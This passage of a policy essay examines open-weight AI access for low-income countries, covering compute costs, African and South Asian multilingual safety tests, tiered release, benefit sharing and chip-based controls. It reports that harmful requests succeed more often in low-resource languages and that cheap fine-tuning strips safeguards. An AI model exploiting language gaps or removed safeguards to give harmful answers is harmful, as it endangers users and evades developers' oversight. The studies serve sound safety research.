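One argument is that the gap in access to computing power will close by itself as models become cheaper to run. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He also cites an Epoch AI analysis that found the price of a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

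The falling price of running AI helps people who want to use it. A health project that needed $1,000 of computing in 2022 could get the same quality for less than $4 two years later. The lower price also helps research, because some of the drop comes from smaller models that match older large ones and fit on a laptop.

Falling prices help less if someone wants to test the newest open models, because these models keep improving and the largest have grown. Hardware prices have fallen more slowly, by about 30% a year in the same Stanford figures. If rents fell at that rate for three years, renting seven chips for a month at the world average price would still cost about $12,700.

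Gomes adds that the cost of running finished models is falling fastest, while the computing power for advanced training is still concentrating in a few countries. He also expects cheap access through company APIs to replace dependence on hardware with dependence on the companies. A researcher who moves from her own copy of a model to a cheaper API gives up the independence that came with having the weights. Gomes proposes building safety controls into the chips, an idea that belongs to the debate about restricting open weights.

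### Programmes that supply computing power

India has done the most to make chips cheap for its own researchers. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, and by late 2025 officials reported that more than 38,000 chips were available for an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) per chip per hour. Private companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the cost for approved Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. At that average rate, seven chips would cost about $3,800 a month, a tenth of the world average. The mission's safety strand has also funded work on bias and deepfake detection.

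A low-income country would struggle to copy India's subsidy scheme. India is a lower-middle-income country, but its size gives it a large budget and a large market to bargain with. The World Bank warns that such subsidies are expensive to sustain, and that strict entry rules tend to favour established start-ups and prestigious universities. The scheme does not directly benefit foreign researchers.

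In Africa, private companies and foreign donors have led efforts to expand computing power. In the best-known project, the London-based company Cassava Technologies plans to install 12,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco at a cost of up to $720 million, Techpoint Africa reported. None of these five countries is a low-income country.

Spheron, which competes with Cassava for customers, says that by mid-2026 Cassava had 3,000 chips running in South Africa and business customers had reserved all of them. Intelligent CIO Africa reported that Cassava has also signed an agreement to give access to more than 3,000 members of the South African AI Association. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the members share a small part of the capacity or get what businesses leave unused. Some of Cassava's computing power reaches low-income countries through charity. The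 Rockefeller Foundation lists Rising Academies as one of the recipients. More than 13,000 pupils in Rwanda have used the company's teaching tools.

The African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town is more suited to researchers. It will combine a cluster of chips on campus with cloud access through the Mozilla Foundation and expects to support hundreds of researchers and students over three years, according to AI4D's *African Compute Initiative*. It will connect AI4D laboratories at institutions across Africa, so researchers in low-income countries could gain access without a data centre in their own countries. The British and Canadian governments fund it through a £58 million programme, iAfrica reported, though that sum covers much more than chips. UNDP is also setting up small computing centres for start-ups and universities. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* links these centres to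 the agency's solar power systems, which operate in countries including Rwanda and Malawi.

Donors have to choose between buying chips and paying for cloud time. Tsado and Lee argue strongly for buying. By their estimate, $1 million of cloud credits gives ten start-ups five hours a day on one chip for two years, while the same money spent on chips in Africa gives fifteen start-ups ten hours a day for five years, or 7.5 times as many hours. That estimate assumes a cloud price of $33 an hour. At the 2026 world average price, buying gives only about twice as many hours, and at Spheron's price cloud credits give more. Chips in Africa have other merits, such as training local engineers, but they need reliable power and staff that many institutions lack. Cloud credits are therefore probably the better start for a small safety group in a low-income country.

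None of these programmes is mainly for safety research. The Canadian funder IDRC's page *Africa Compute Initiative* describes a project for development problems within a programme that promotes "safe and responsible" AI. The Cape Town cluster is still the most promising for safety work, because the university also hosts the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, whose members helped write the 2026 proposal for African safety tests. The tests would cost little. At the world average rate, $100,000 of cloud credit would pay for about 650 three-hour tests like the one in Luganda, each on a trillion-parameter model.

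## Language research and safety testing built on open models

A test in Luganda costs little to run, but it is harder to find people who speak Luganda well enough to write the requests and judge the answers. This gives researchers in poor countries an advantage they lack in most other parts of AI, so if access to models leads to a real contribution anywhere, it should be in language work.

### BLOOM

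People who receive a finished model can train it further, but its developers have already chosen its languages, training texts and licence. Volunteers made many of those choices for BLOOM, a model released in July 2022. More than 1,200 people registered with BigScience, the collaboration that built it, and Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, traced direct contributions to 365 of them. Contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Akiki and colleagues name about 30 of those countries, and the only African ones they name are Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, none of which is a low-income country.

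BigScience had 30 working groups, which tried to decide by consensus. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project chose languages, a process that gave outsiders the most influence. The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which includes most languages of sub-Saharan Africa, on the advice of language communities. Any three fluent speakers could then add a language if they agreed to select texts and guide how the project processed them. Fluent speakers also set the filters that removed spam and other junk for their own languages. Another group drafted an ethical charter and a licence that forbids certain harmful uses.

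Speakers could use this influence to get Luganda included in BLOOM, but they could not supply text that did not exist. The training data includes 22 sub-Saharan languages, almost half of BLOOM's 46, but they make up less than 0.03% of the text. It contains 4.6 megabytes of Luganda, about as much as ten novels, and 485 gigabytes of English, roughly 100,000 times as much.

France lent the supercomputer for a fixed period, so the training date could not be negotiated. BigScience was not a legal entity and could not pay contributors, which favoured people whose employers or savings gave them free time. When consensus was too slow to meet a deadline, staff from Hugging Face, a company that had helped start the project, often finished the work. The group also designed a permanent international body to govern the data but failed to set it up before training began.

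People who took part in BLOOM helped make decisions about the model. This comes close to partnership on Arnstein's ladder of participation, because they could shape the model before it was built. Their power was limited to BLOOM, and the organised work ended in May 2022. The licence had a longer influence, since *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) credits BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, with pioneering licensing and governance norms for open language models.

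### Masakhane

BigScience got some of its advice on African languages from Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on language technology "for Africans, by Africans" (*Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, 2021). Its members founded it in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference, to work on machine translation. *Masakhane* (2020) lists its authors in random order, in protest at the status researchers attach to being named first.

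Masakhane's members first identified who must take part in building a good translation system, including people who write texts, people who translate and collect them, and people who judge the output. Some of these people had no contact with each other, which caused faults such as badly matched sentence pairs when curators never spoke to the writers. The network brought them together online through Slack and GitHub and offered mentoring in return for work. Contributors to *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) came from universities in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Namibia, from companies, and from the South African parliament. The project produced 46 translation benchmarks covering 39 African languages, according to *Power to the People?* (2022).

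By 2026 Masakhane was also distributing money. In January its African Languages Hub invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages and for tests of how models perform in everyday African conditions, with funding from the British and Canadian governments, the Gates Foundation and Google's charity, according to the Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* (2026). News Ghana's *Tech Giants Open Call to Bridge Africa's AI Language Gap* reports that a larger programme, LINGUA Africa, followed in May and offers up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in Microsoft and Google cloud credits to projects that apply language technology.

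More than 800 people and groups from 64 countries applied for LINGUA grants, and 26 received them, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Whitehead's *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (2026) reports that more than 500 million people speak those languages. The Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants* lists three funding categories: data; models and tools; and practical applications. None is specifically for safety, though a safety test could qualify as a tool.

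Some African groups now build their own models. In October 2026 the South African start-up Vambo AI released MORENA, an open-weight model trained from scratch on 12 African languages, English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). It has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than BLOOM, and fits on a laptop. Four South African universities are developing models for isiXhosa, isiZulu and Sepedi. In iAfrica's *South African Universities Join Forces to Build AI Language Models*, Melissa Densmore of the University of Cape Town said the aim was "shaping global AI knowledge rather than just importing and using technologies". Much poorer countries such as Malawi may struggle to do the same.

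### Why safety training in English can fail elsewhere

Developers usually train a model first on an enormous amount of text, which teaches it language. They then train it on a much smaller set of harmful and harmless requests with suitable answers, most of them in English. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages, which have little digital text, than in English.

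One explanation is that the second stage of training links refusal to the internal patterns that harmful English requests produce. A Yoruba request with the same meaning may produce those patterns weakly or not at all, so the model understands enough to answer but does not refuse. *LSR* (2026), a study of West African languages, gives this explanation and cites earlier work in which training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require the model's weights.

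The opposite problem is that a model may be so poor at a language that it cannot answer any request, harmful or not. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful requests in Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger. Before extra training, the model appeared to refuse all 500. But Google's Gemini rated 96% of these refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless requests. Its responses often did not engage with the Hausa text at all.

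A refusal rate alone therefore cannot show that a model is safe. The Hausa result also suggests that a model could become more dangerous as its Hausa improves, unless it gets safety training in Hausa at the same time.

### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 found

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the African studies, covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Swahili, Wolof and isiZulu. Many of its authors belong to Masakhane. The two lead authors also work at a German university, and one co-author works at Addis Ababa University in Ethiopia, a low-income country.

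For each language, the team created about 500 realistic situations from a country where people speak it, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each situation. They used xAI's Grok 3 to draft the requests in English, partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects such as ethnic tension. They translated the requests with Google's software. Native speakers checked the translations, and three of them labelled each request as safe or unsafe.

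Azime and colleagues used these requests to test ordinary chat models and guard models, which screen requests before a chat model answers. Nearly half the guard models had an F1 score of 53% or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in the African languages. F1 penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms, and random guessing would score about 50% because half the requests are harmful. The chat models did better at this task, but when they failed to help with harmful requests, the cause was often garbled language, as in the Hausa study.

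*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers more than twice as often in Yoruba as in English. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, both open-weight, did worse in Pidgin. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved about the same in all three languages, so the gap is not inevitable. Aya 101 looked much safer in Yoruba than in English, but only because it understood little Yoruba.

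South Asian languages have far more speakers, but safety results still vary widely between them. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), who work for the American company Oracle, tested ten models with 500 requests in each of 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Nepali. Eighteen native speakers and reviewers helped with the translations. GPT-4o judged 19% of the 60,000 answers unsafe. When the request asked whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, the verdict was "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

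In *IndicSafe*, a model's answers to the same request got the same safety verdict in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because one different verdict out of 12 is enough to break agreement. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual verdict, all 12 would agree only about one time in eight. Some of the disagreement comes from the judge, whose verdicts matched human reviewers' well but not perfectly. The models with the most unsafe answers, versions of Qwen and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters, were old and small by 2026 standards. The study is good evidence that safety varies between languages, but weaker evidence of how badly the best current models perform.

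### When researchers needed the weights

Most of this testing requires only API access.

| Study | Languages | Scale | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azime and colleagues | Ten African languages and English | About 2,000 requests per language | API for closed models; weights to train guard models |
| *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* | Hausa | 500 harmful requests, plus harmless ones | Ability to train the model, which normally means having the weights |
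| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin, English | Six models | Queries only |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 12 South Asian languages | 6,000 requests, ten models | API only |

Cost can limit the testing of models through APIs. To save money, Azime and colleagues tried only one wording of the instructions with paid models, compared with five with free models.

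Researchers needed the weights to fix faults. Azime and colleagues used their data to train small guard models that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. They also built a detector for genuine refusals that did 44% better on average than existing ones. *IndicGuard* (2026) offers a guard model for Indian languages that blocked none of the harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in a standard test. That result is reassuring only if the model also catches harmful requests, since a model that blocked nothing would get the same result.

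Guard models may be the most useful product of this research for low-income countries. A hospital can put one in front of any chat model, including a closed model it reaches through an API, without asking the developer to change anything.

### What open models know about AI governance

Officials may also use open models to learn about AI policy. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, June 2026) tested whether four of these models get the facts right: Llama 4 Maverick from the United States, Mistral Large 3 from France, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 from China.

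Hung took about 2,990 facts from a database of AI statistics, each giving the value of one indicator for one country in one year between 2010 and 2023. The 18 indicators included AI publications, patents, laws passed, and the computing power used to train a country's models. He asked each model for every fact in three ways, which produced 35,880 answers, and counted a number as correct if it was within 10% of the database value.

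Only 27% of the models' answers were correct, and almost all the others were wrong numbers stated confidently. Fewer than one answer in a thousand was some form of "I don't know."

| Region | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Africa | 35.1% |
| Americas | 30.2% |
| Asia | 28.1% |
| Europe | 24.4% |
| Oceania | 23.5% |

Hung had expected the models to do worst on poorer countries, because less has been written about them. He suggests that the 10% margin favours countries with small numbers. This is unconvincing, because his example compares an error of 9% with one of 20%, and a percentage margin scales with the size of the number. A more likely cause is that models can guess zero and be correct without any information about the country. The benchmark tests them on how many AI laws each of 124 countries passed, and for many countries the answer is probably zero.

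Hung's other explanation is better. The models correctly answered only 1.8% of the questions about computing power and model size, and the database has those figures almost only for rich countries and China. Africa's lead therefore probably comes more from easier questions than from the models knowing more about Africa.

The choice of model mattered more than the region. Mistral's model gave wrong numbers 61% of the time, and Meta's did so 85% of the time. Chinese and Western models did not differ reliably.

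If an official in Malawi asks one of these models how much AI research neighbouring countries publish and puts the answer in a budget request, the number will probably be wrong, and she won't be able to tell from the model's tone. In a negotiation, a government with better statistics could exploit the mistake. Hung advises officials to check every figure against the original source and not to rely on these models at all for facts about computing power. Asking how a country compares with its region reduced the share of wrong numbers from 76% to 67%, which is still far too high. He tested the models without giving them source documents, so an official who provides the relevant document would probably get better answers.

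Hung chose open-weight models so that others could repeat his work on identical copies. But he accessed them through APIs, and some ran at reduced precision. A researcher in a low-income country could also use APIs to avoid renting chips by the hour, but would be less certain which version of a model produced the answers.

### From findings to changes

BLOOM is the clearest example of outside advice changing a model. Its organisers added African languages because language communities recommended it. The change concerned which languages the model covered, and the project had invited the advice.

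No comparable case has turned up for safety. None of the studies described here reports that a developer changed a model, or a regulator changed a rule, because of its findings. Several appeared only in October 2026, leaving little time for a response, but *IndicSafe* came out in March. One of AfriGuard's authors works at Cohere Labs, the research arm of a Canadian developer, so at least one company employs someone who knows the results well. That may lead the company to consider them, but it depends on a personal connection.

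Governments also run joint tests in several languages through the network of AI safety institutes, which includes Kenya. Officials may pay more attention to these tests.

### Whether language work confines poorer countries

A serious objection to this division of labour is that poorer countries supply translations and test results while others decide what safety means. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that people who define harm also set the limits of what researchers and policymakers discuss, and that large technology companies have most of this power even when models are open.

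The African work offers some support for this. AfriGuard's ten categories of harm draw partly on the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, though the team also consulted two experts on AI governance in Africa and added African concerns. Microsoft and Google help fund LINGUA Africa and provide its computing credits on their own clouds. *Power to the People?* warns that companies with a lot of computing power may gain more from community-collected data than the speakers do. Akiki and colleagues describe a related danger, "helicopter research", in which distant institutions direct and own work on other people's languages.

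Chege's proposal to trade expertise for access partly answers this objection. In her Brookings essay, she cites Hamza Chaudhry's warning that AI could spread disinformation in languages that nobody has tested. Her argument is strongest where the danger crosses borders. Somebody who speaks no Yoruba can use translation software to exploit a model's weakness in Yoruba, so developers have reason to care even if they sell nothing in Nigeria.

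But the expertise may not be scarce enough to support the argument. Oracle employees in the United States produced a test in 12 South Asian languages with the help of 18 native speakers and reviewers. AfriGuard used software for its first drafts and needed native speakers to check them, but companies can hire native speakers too. The 800 applications for 26 LINGUA grants suggest that funding is scarcer than language researchers.

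Findings from language research can apply to safety testing more broadly. Research on African languages showed that incompetence can look like refusal, which matters in any safety test where a model might not understand the question. The greater risk is that researchers in poorer countries can get funding only for language work, which keeps them out of research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and the control of highly capable systems.

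Governments that buy AI could also write these tests into their contracts. A health ministry could require any chatbot it buys to reach a minimum AfriGuard score in the local language. A large developer might not retrain its model for a small country's contract, but a local supplier could meet the requirement by adding a guard model.

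## Proposals to restrict open weights or replace them with supervised access

The guard models for African languages exist because researchers could download a model and retrain it. Other people can retrain a model for cyberattacks or weapons work, so several researchers have proposed limits on who gets the weights of the most capable models. Such limits could deprive low-income countries of models they cannot build themselves, but could also give them some protection from people who would use those models against them.

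### The case for restriction

Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. *Beyond the binary*, a mid-2025 paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, bases its case for restriction largely on this fact.

Safety training gives little protection once people have the weights, because further training can undo it. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that very little further training was enough, both on an open model and on a closed one that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. On the closed model, it cost less than 20 US cents. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in 2025 that methods for making safeguards resist tampering were still inadequate. Gomes reports both findings, although he opposes most restrictions.

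People can also weaken safeguards by accident. CFG cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning made models less safe, often without standard tests detecting the change. Open weights are supposed to make this kind of fine-tuning possible in poor countries. A team that retrains a model on clinic notes in Hausa could improve its Hausa but make it worse at refusing harmful requests, and few people have the tools to notice.

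Licences don't solve the problem either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

Low-income countries may suffer most from misuse, because a model spreads much faster than the means of defending against it. CFG wants governments to set up teams that detect AI-assisted attacks, rehearse their response, and tighten control of laboratory equipment and dangerous biological data. A country that struggles to pay its nurses will do this late, if at all. A criminal group abroad can use a retrained model to attack a hospital in Malawi as easily as one in Munich, and the Munich hospital probably has better security staff. Restricting weights could therefore protect Malawi more than the country that imposes the restriction.

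How much protection it would give is uncertain. CFG acknowledges that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models when it wrote, but argues that waiting for such misuse would be a serious mistake. Experts also differed widely on how urgent the danger was. The US National Academies found that specialised biological design tools could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation studied general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance in biology. Both agreed that an attacker still needed considerable expertise.

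Restriction also depends on every capable developer taking part. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk because it might help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but the comparison shows that one company's caution has little effect if another publishes a similar model. Open models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months, so a single developer that withholds its weights gives the world only that long to prepare. The delay is most useful to countries that already have people who can do this work.

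### An early statement from African researchers

African safety researchers have themselves written about the risks of open models. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued that Global South countries could help determine whether AI causes a global catastrophe. One of their reasons was that some of these countries have people who could fine-tune open models, which might lead to highly capable AI that pursues goals at odds with human values. By "highly capable" they meant a system that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands its own strategic position.

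The fine-tuning described in earlier sections falls far short of that. It changes a model's behavior much more than it raises the model's overall ability, so the danger depends mostly on how capable the published model already is. The paper's leading examples are India, Singapore and Brazil, none of them low-income. In Burundi, misuse of a finished model is a more realistic worry than someone turning it into a superhuman planner.

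Abungu and colleagues argue that a country's domestic AI rules become globally important if developers keep publishing powerful models, because people in that country can then alter them. The same holds if the country has data centres that train advanced AI, or workers whose feedback trains it. Their argument implies that if developers stopped publishing, the first of these reasons would disappear. Other governments would then have less to fear from weak rules in a country such as Uganda, but also less reason to consult it.

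### Tiered release

CFG proposes degrees of openness, in which developers would open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most existing models could stay open, but stricter arrangements would apply to models that cross a danger threshold.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Run, inspect, retrain and copy the model |
| Verified download | Researchers whose credentials the provider has checked | Work with the weights under security rules |
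| Sandbox | Researchers and developers admitted to a closed environment | Experiment with the model without holding the weights |
| No outside release | Nobody outside | Nothing |

The verified tier is modeled on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give sensitive data to approved researchers who accept security conditions. Like Meta's restricted release of LLaMA, it would fail if a single recipient leaked the model weights.

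Evaluators would decide where a model belongs by testing how much it would help with specific threats, such as a cyberattack. CFG recommends the UK institute's "safety case", a document that sets out a precise claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting them. A developer might claim, for example, that its model would not significantly help an amateur make a pathogen. For an open-weight model, the evidence would have to include tests of a copy without its safeguards, because users can remove them and tests with the safeguards in place would measure little of the risk.

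AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. International standards bodies could later adopt them, but CFG considers those bodies too slow for now. The developer would meanwhile apply the thresholds to its own model. In 2025, OpenAI similarly tested its planned open-weight model against its internal safety framework and decided, without outside oversight, to delay the release.

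The institutes also have different priorities. CFG describes Britain's as focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's as more concerned with particular applications. It hopes that their international network will agree on common standards. The proposal gives low-income countries no role in setting thresholds. They have reasons to want one, because damage that would ruin a small economy can fall below a threshold set in dollars, as Ireri, Abungu and colleagues pointed out in their African testing proposal. A government with such an economy might want a stricter rule than the developer does.

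The Ugandan team that tests refusals in Luganda would be little affected if its model stayed in the open tier. If the newest model moved to verified download, the team would have to prove its credentials to a provider that may never have heard of its university, the situation Sienka Dounia described to Brookings. It would also have to pay for secure storage on top of chips. A sandbox could suit the team better in one respect, because the provider could run the model on its own hardware. But a colleague in Dakar would need the same provider's permission to repeat the test.

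CFG acknowledges that some models may become too dangerous for any tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them", and thinks this may be the safest course. It suggests that agreement among governments, safety institutions and technical experts could support such a decision. For a low-income country, who belongs to that group would matter more than how the tiers are designed.

Technical advances could reduce the number of models that need restriction. Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, to lock weights so that only approved users can modify them, and to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. All three methods are at an early stage. Reliable erasure would help poor countries most, because anyone could then download the model without applying for access.

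### Supervised access and benefit sharing

If developers withhold weights, other countries will want something in exchange. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) examines ways to give Global Majority countries more access to AI and more influence over it while respecting the security and commercial concerns of the states that lead in AI. It considers options from building models domestically to structured access to models that companies already run, and proposes three approaches: interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a Centre for the Governance of AI report that shares three authors with the earlier paper, gives examples of what these approaches could involve.

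Interest alignment means looking for arrangements that both sides have selfish reasons to keep. The Export-Import Bank of the United States finances purchases of American AI by poorer countries. The buyer gets a service, the company gets a customer, and the US government gets an ally that is less dependent on China. These arrangements have been small. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the bank authorised nearly $8 million for AI, enough to buy about 200 of Nvidia's most expensive chips. A larger bargain would offer countries access to advanced AI if they followed agreed safety rules.

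Participatory architecture refers to the institutions in which countries negotiate such bargains. Adan and colleagues recommend stronger regional bodies so that small states can speak together. Dennis and colleagues want a dedicated forum on sharing AI's benefits, and representation for low- and middle-income countries wherever governments discuss AI risks, even when benefits are not on the agenda. Representation lets a country state its views, but its share in decisions depends on the voting rules, and neither proposal would oblige developers to follow a vote.

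Safety assurance means giving the leading states good reason to believe that wider access will not spread dangerous capabilities. A provider might let the Ugandan team query an unreleased model while recording the requests and keeping the weights. The team could then use a model that no developer would publish, but the provider would see the team's unfinished research, including any embarrassing results.

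*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) ties benefits to restrictions more explicitly. It combines redistributing economic gains and transferring technology with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it sets out what countries need to have in place before they can take part. Countries with the weakest institutions will probably meet those conditions last.

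#### What countries would receive

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that rich countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. The resources include computing power, training data and skilled people, which are of little use separately. Several states could pool computers, much as European countries pooled money for the CERN physics laboratory, and let researchers elsewhere use them.

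People can get access to a model through an app, an API or published weights, but prices that are low in rich countries can be high in poor ones. At the January 2025 price of $20 a month, a year's subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost about a fifth of average annual income in a country at the top of the low-income group. Companies could charge less in poor countries, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount. Governments could also subsidise access, as donors do for vaccines through Gavi.

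Money is the most flexible of the three because a government could spend it on AI, or on electricity if it thought that more urgent. Companies and their shareholders would probably resist paying, and there is no established system for redistributing one industry's profits across borders.

#### The price of conditional access

The report lists five problems with benefit sharing. Markets may spread AI's benefits anyway, which would make the effort redundant. The parties' interests may differ too much for them to agree. Wider access may increase misuse or speed up a dangerous race between developers. Leading states may refuse to share what gives them an advantage. Powerful countries may use the benefits for coercion.

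Supervised access differs from open weights most in the risk of coercion. Dennis and colleagues count it among the advantages of cloud computing that a provider can adjust or withdraw it as needed. A health ministry that has built its records system on donated cloud access would see this as a risk, particularly before a United Nations vote that the donor wants to influence. They note that influence over recipients may seem a benefit to states that share AI for geopolitical reasons and a harm to people who want poorer countries to be independent.

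Competition between providers might limit the pressure they can put on users. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China significantly influences how AI's benefits spread. A country with offers from both could ask for better terms, or could find that accepting one offer means losing the other. A binding agreement that fixed the conditions in advance and let an independent body hear disputes would help more. Without such an agreement, a team that gives up open weights for supervised access gets more capable models and cheaper computing, but can no longer continue its work if the provider objects.

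### Does restriction push people into unmonitored channels?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting open weights could reduce safety. He argues that if governments close off open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled hardware, unapproved tools and suppliers outside Western rules, which are harder for regulators to monitor. He accepts that limits may be right for extreme dangers. He also expects restriction to work better alongside subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which partly supports the proposals for supervised access.

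Most of his evidence that use moves elsewhere concerns other things, such as chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, or at least 4,000 chips at $40,000 each. The case shows that buyers will evade controls on hardware, but nobody in it was trying to obtain forbidden weights.

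Gomes also points out that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that free software lets people run compressed models at home. Publishing was legal during this growth, so it reflects demand for open models but is weak evidence of where that demand would go under a ban. His third piece of evidence is a survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey does show evasion, but of employers' bans on tools such as chatbots.

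The leak of LLaMA would support Gomes's argument better, since its developer had restricted the weights. He also draws a parallel with the failed American attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which people could copy as easily as any other file. But in both examples, people other than the owner already had copies. If a developer never shares the weights, others can copy them only by stealing them. Users may then move to another developer's open model, which is likely to be less capable, at least for a while.

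His prediction is therefore plausible for ordinary models that many developers can produce, but much less so for a model that only two or three companies can build.

Gomes's second objection is that further training can strip the safeguards from closed models as well, so policy should deal with the training itself rather than restrict weights. The experiments by Qi and colleagues do show that a closed model is not automatically safe. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and close the customer's account, none of which it can do once the weights are on someone else's computer.

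### Checks built into chips

Gomes would leave weights in circulation and put the controls in the hardware that runs them. His main example is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed design that would add a second processor to an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. The added processor would check that the chip was following agreed rules and could prove this to an inspector without revealing the user's data. He proposes three rules to begin with:

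1. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing.
2. The most capable models would run only as registered copies, which users could not duplicate without authorisation.
3. Chips would report at regular intervals that they were following the rules, and a chip that missed a report would lose some of its abilities.

The first rule would miss the removal of safeguards, the danger that Gomes himself emphasises. He complains that European law overlooks it because it takes so little computing, and a threshold for training runs would have the same gap. The harmless Luganda fine-tuning job in the earlier calculation, with 10 million tokens, needed only 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A record-keeping threshold of 10²³, the figure that European guidelines use to help identify general-purpose models, would be about 200,000 times too high to catch that job, and a threshold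 low enough to catch it would require records of almost every student project.

The second rule conflicts with open weights because it prevents people from downloading and sharing a model without authorisation. It replaces open access with another form of supervised access, enforced by the chip. Although the proposal was meant to keep models open, it restricts at least the most capable ones.

There are also practical difficulties. Existing chips would keep working for years without the new controls. Poor countries often depend on older or second-hand equipment, so they might escape the controls for longest, and buyers might then distrust systems that run on it. Secure computing already on sale runs mostly on ordinary processors, which were on average about 12 times slower than AI chips in one test of DeepSeek models. Gomes suggests licences that a chip can check offline and renew when a connection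 is available, so it would not need to be online constantly.

#### Who would hold the switch

A chip that slows down when it fails to send a required report gives power to whoever writes the rules and issues the licences. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a few firms and the governments with authority over them would start in a strong position. Governments can already refuse to export chips, and these controls would also let them disable chips that a university in Kigali, for example, had already bought.

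Gomes cites warnings that governments could use such controls to shut down inconvenient but lawful computing, and that even allies might refuse chips with a remote off-switch. As safeguards, he proposes requiring several parties to sign any order to disable a chip, logging every order where auditors can read it, letting the rules expire unless their makers renew them, and giving civil society groups a right of challenge. He would also let regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union, check compliance and settle disputes.

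These remedies would give low-income countries more power than tiered release or benefit sharing does if the African Union or its members held one of the required signatures, because they could then veto any attempt to disable chips. But supplier countries would have to give up control, and Gomes offers them mainly the prospect of a single standard and wider markets. It is safer to assume that the technology would arrive before the shared control and so increase supplier power.

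He wants a world body above the regional authorities, with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would review records from the chips, investigate suspicious patterns and respond to violations in stages, from demanding repairs to cutting off access to approved computers. Under the nuclear treaty that strengthened the IAEA, states without nuclear weapons renounce them in exchange for help with peaceful technology.

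The IAEA is a mixed precedent for poor countries. It gives technical help to members that could not develop nuclear technology alone, and every member has a vote in its General Conference. But its 35-member Board of Governors, which handles violations, sets aside seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. An AI agency with this structure would give Malawi a vote in the assembly but leave enforcement mostly to the countries that make the chips and the models.

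### Who wrote the American and European rules

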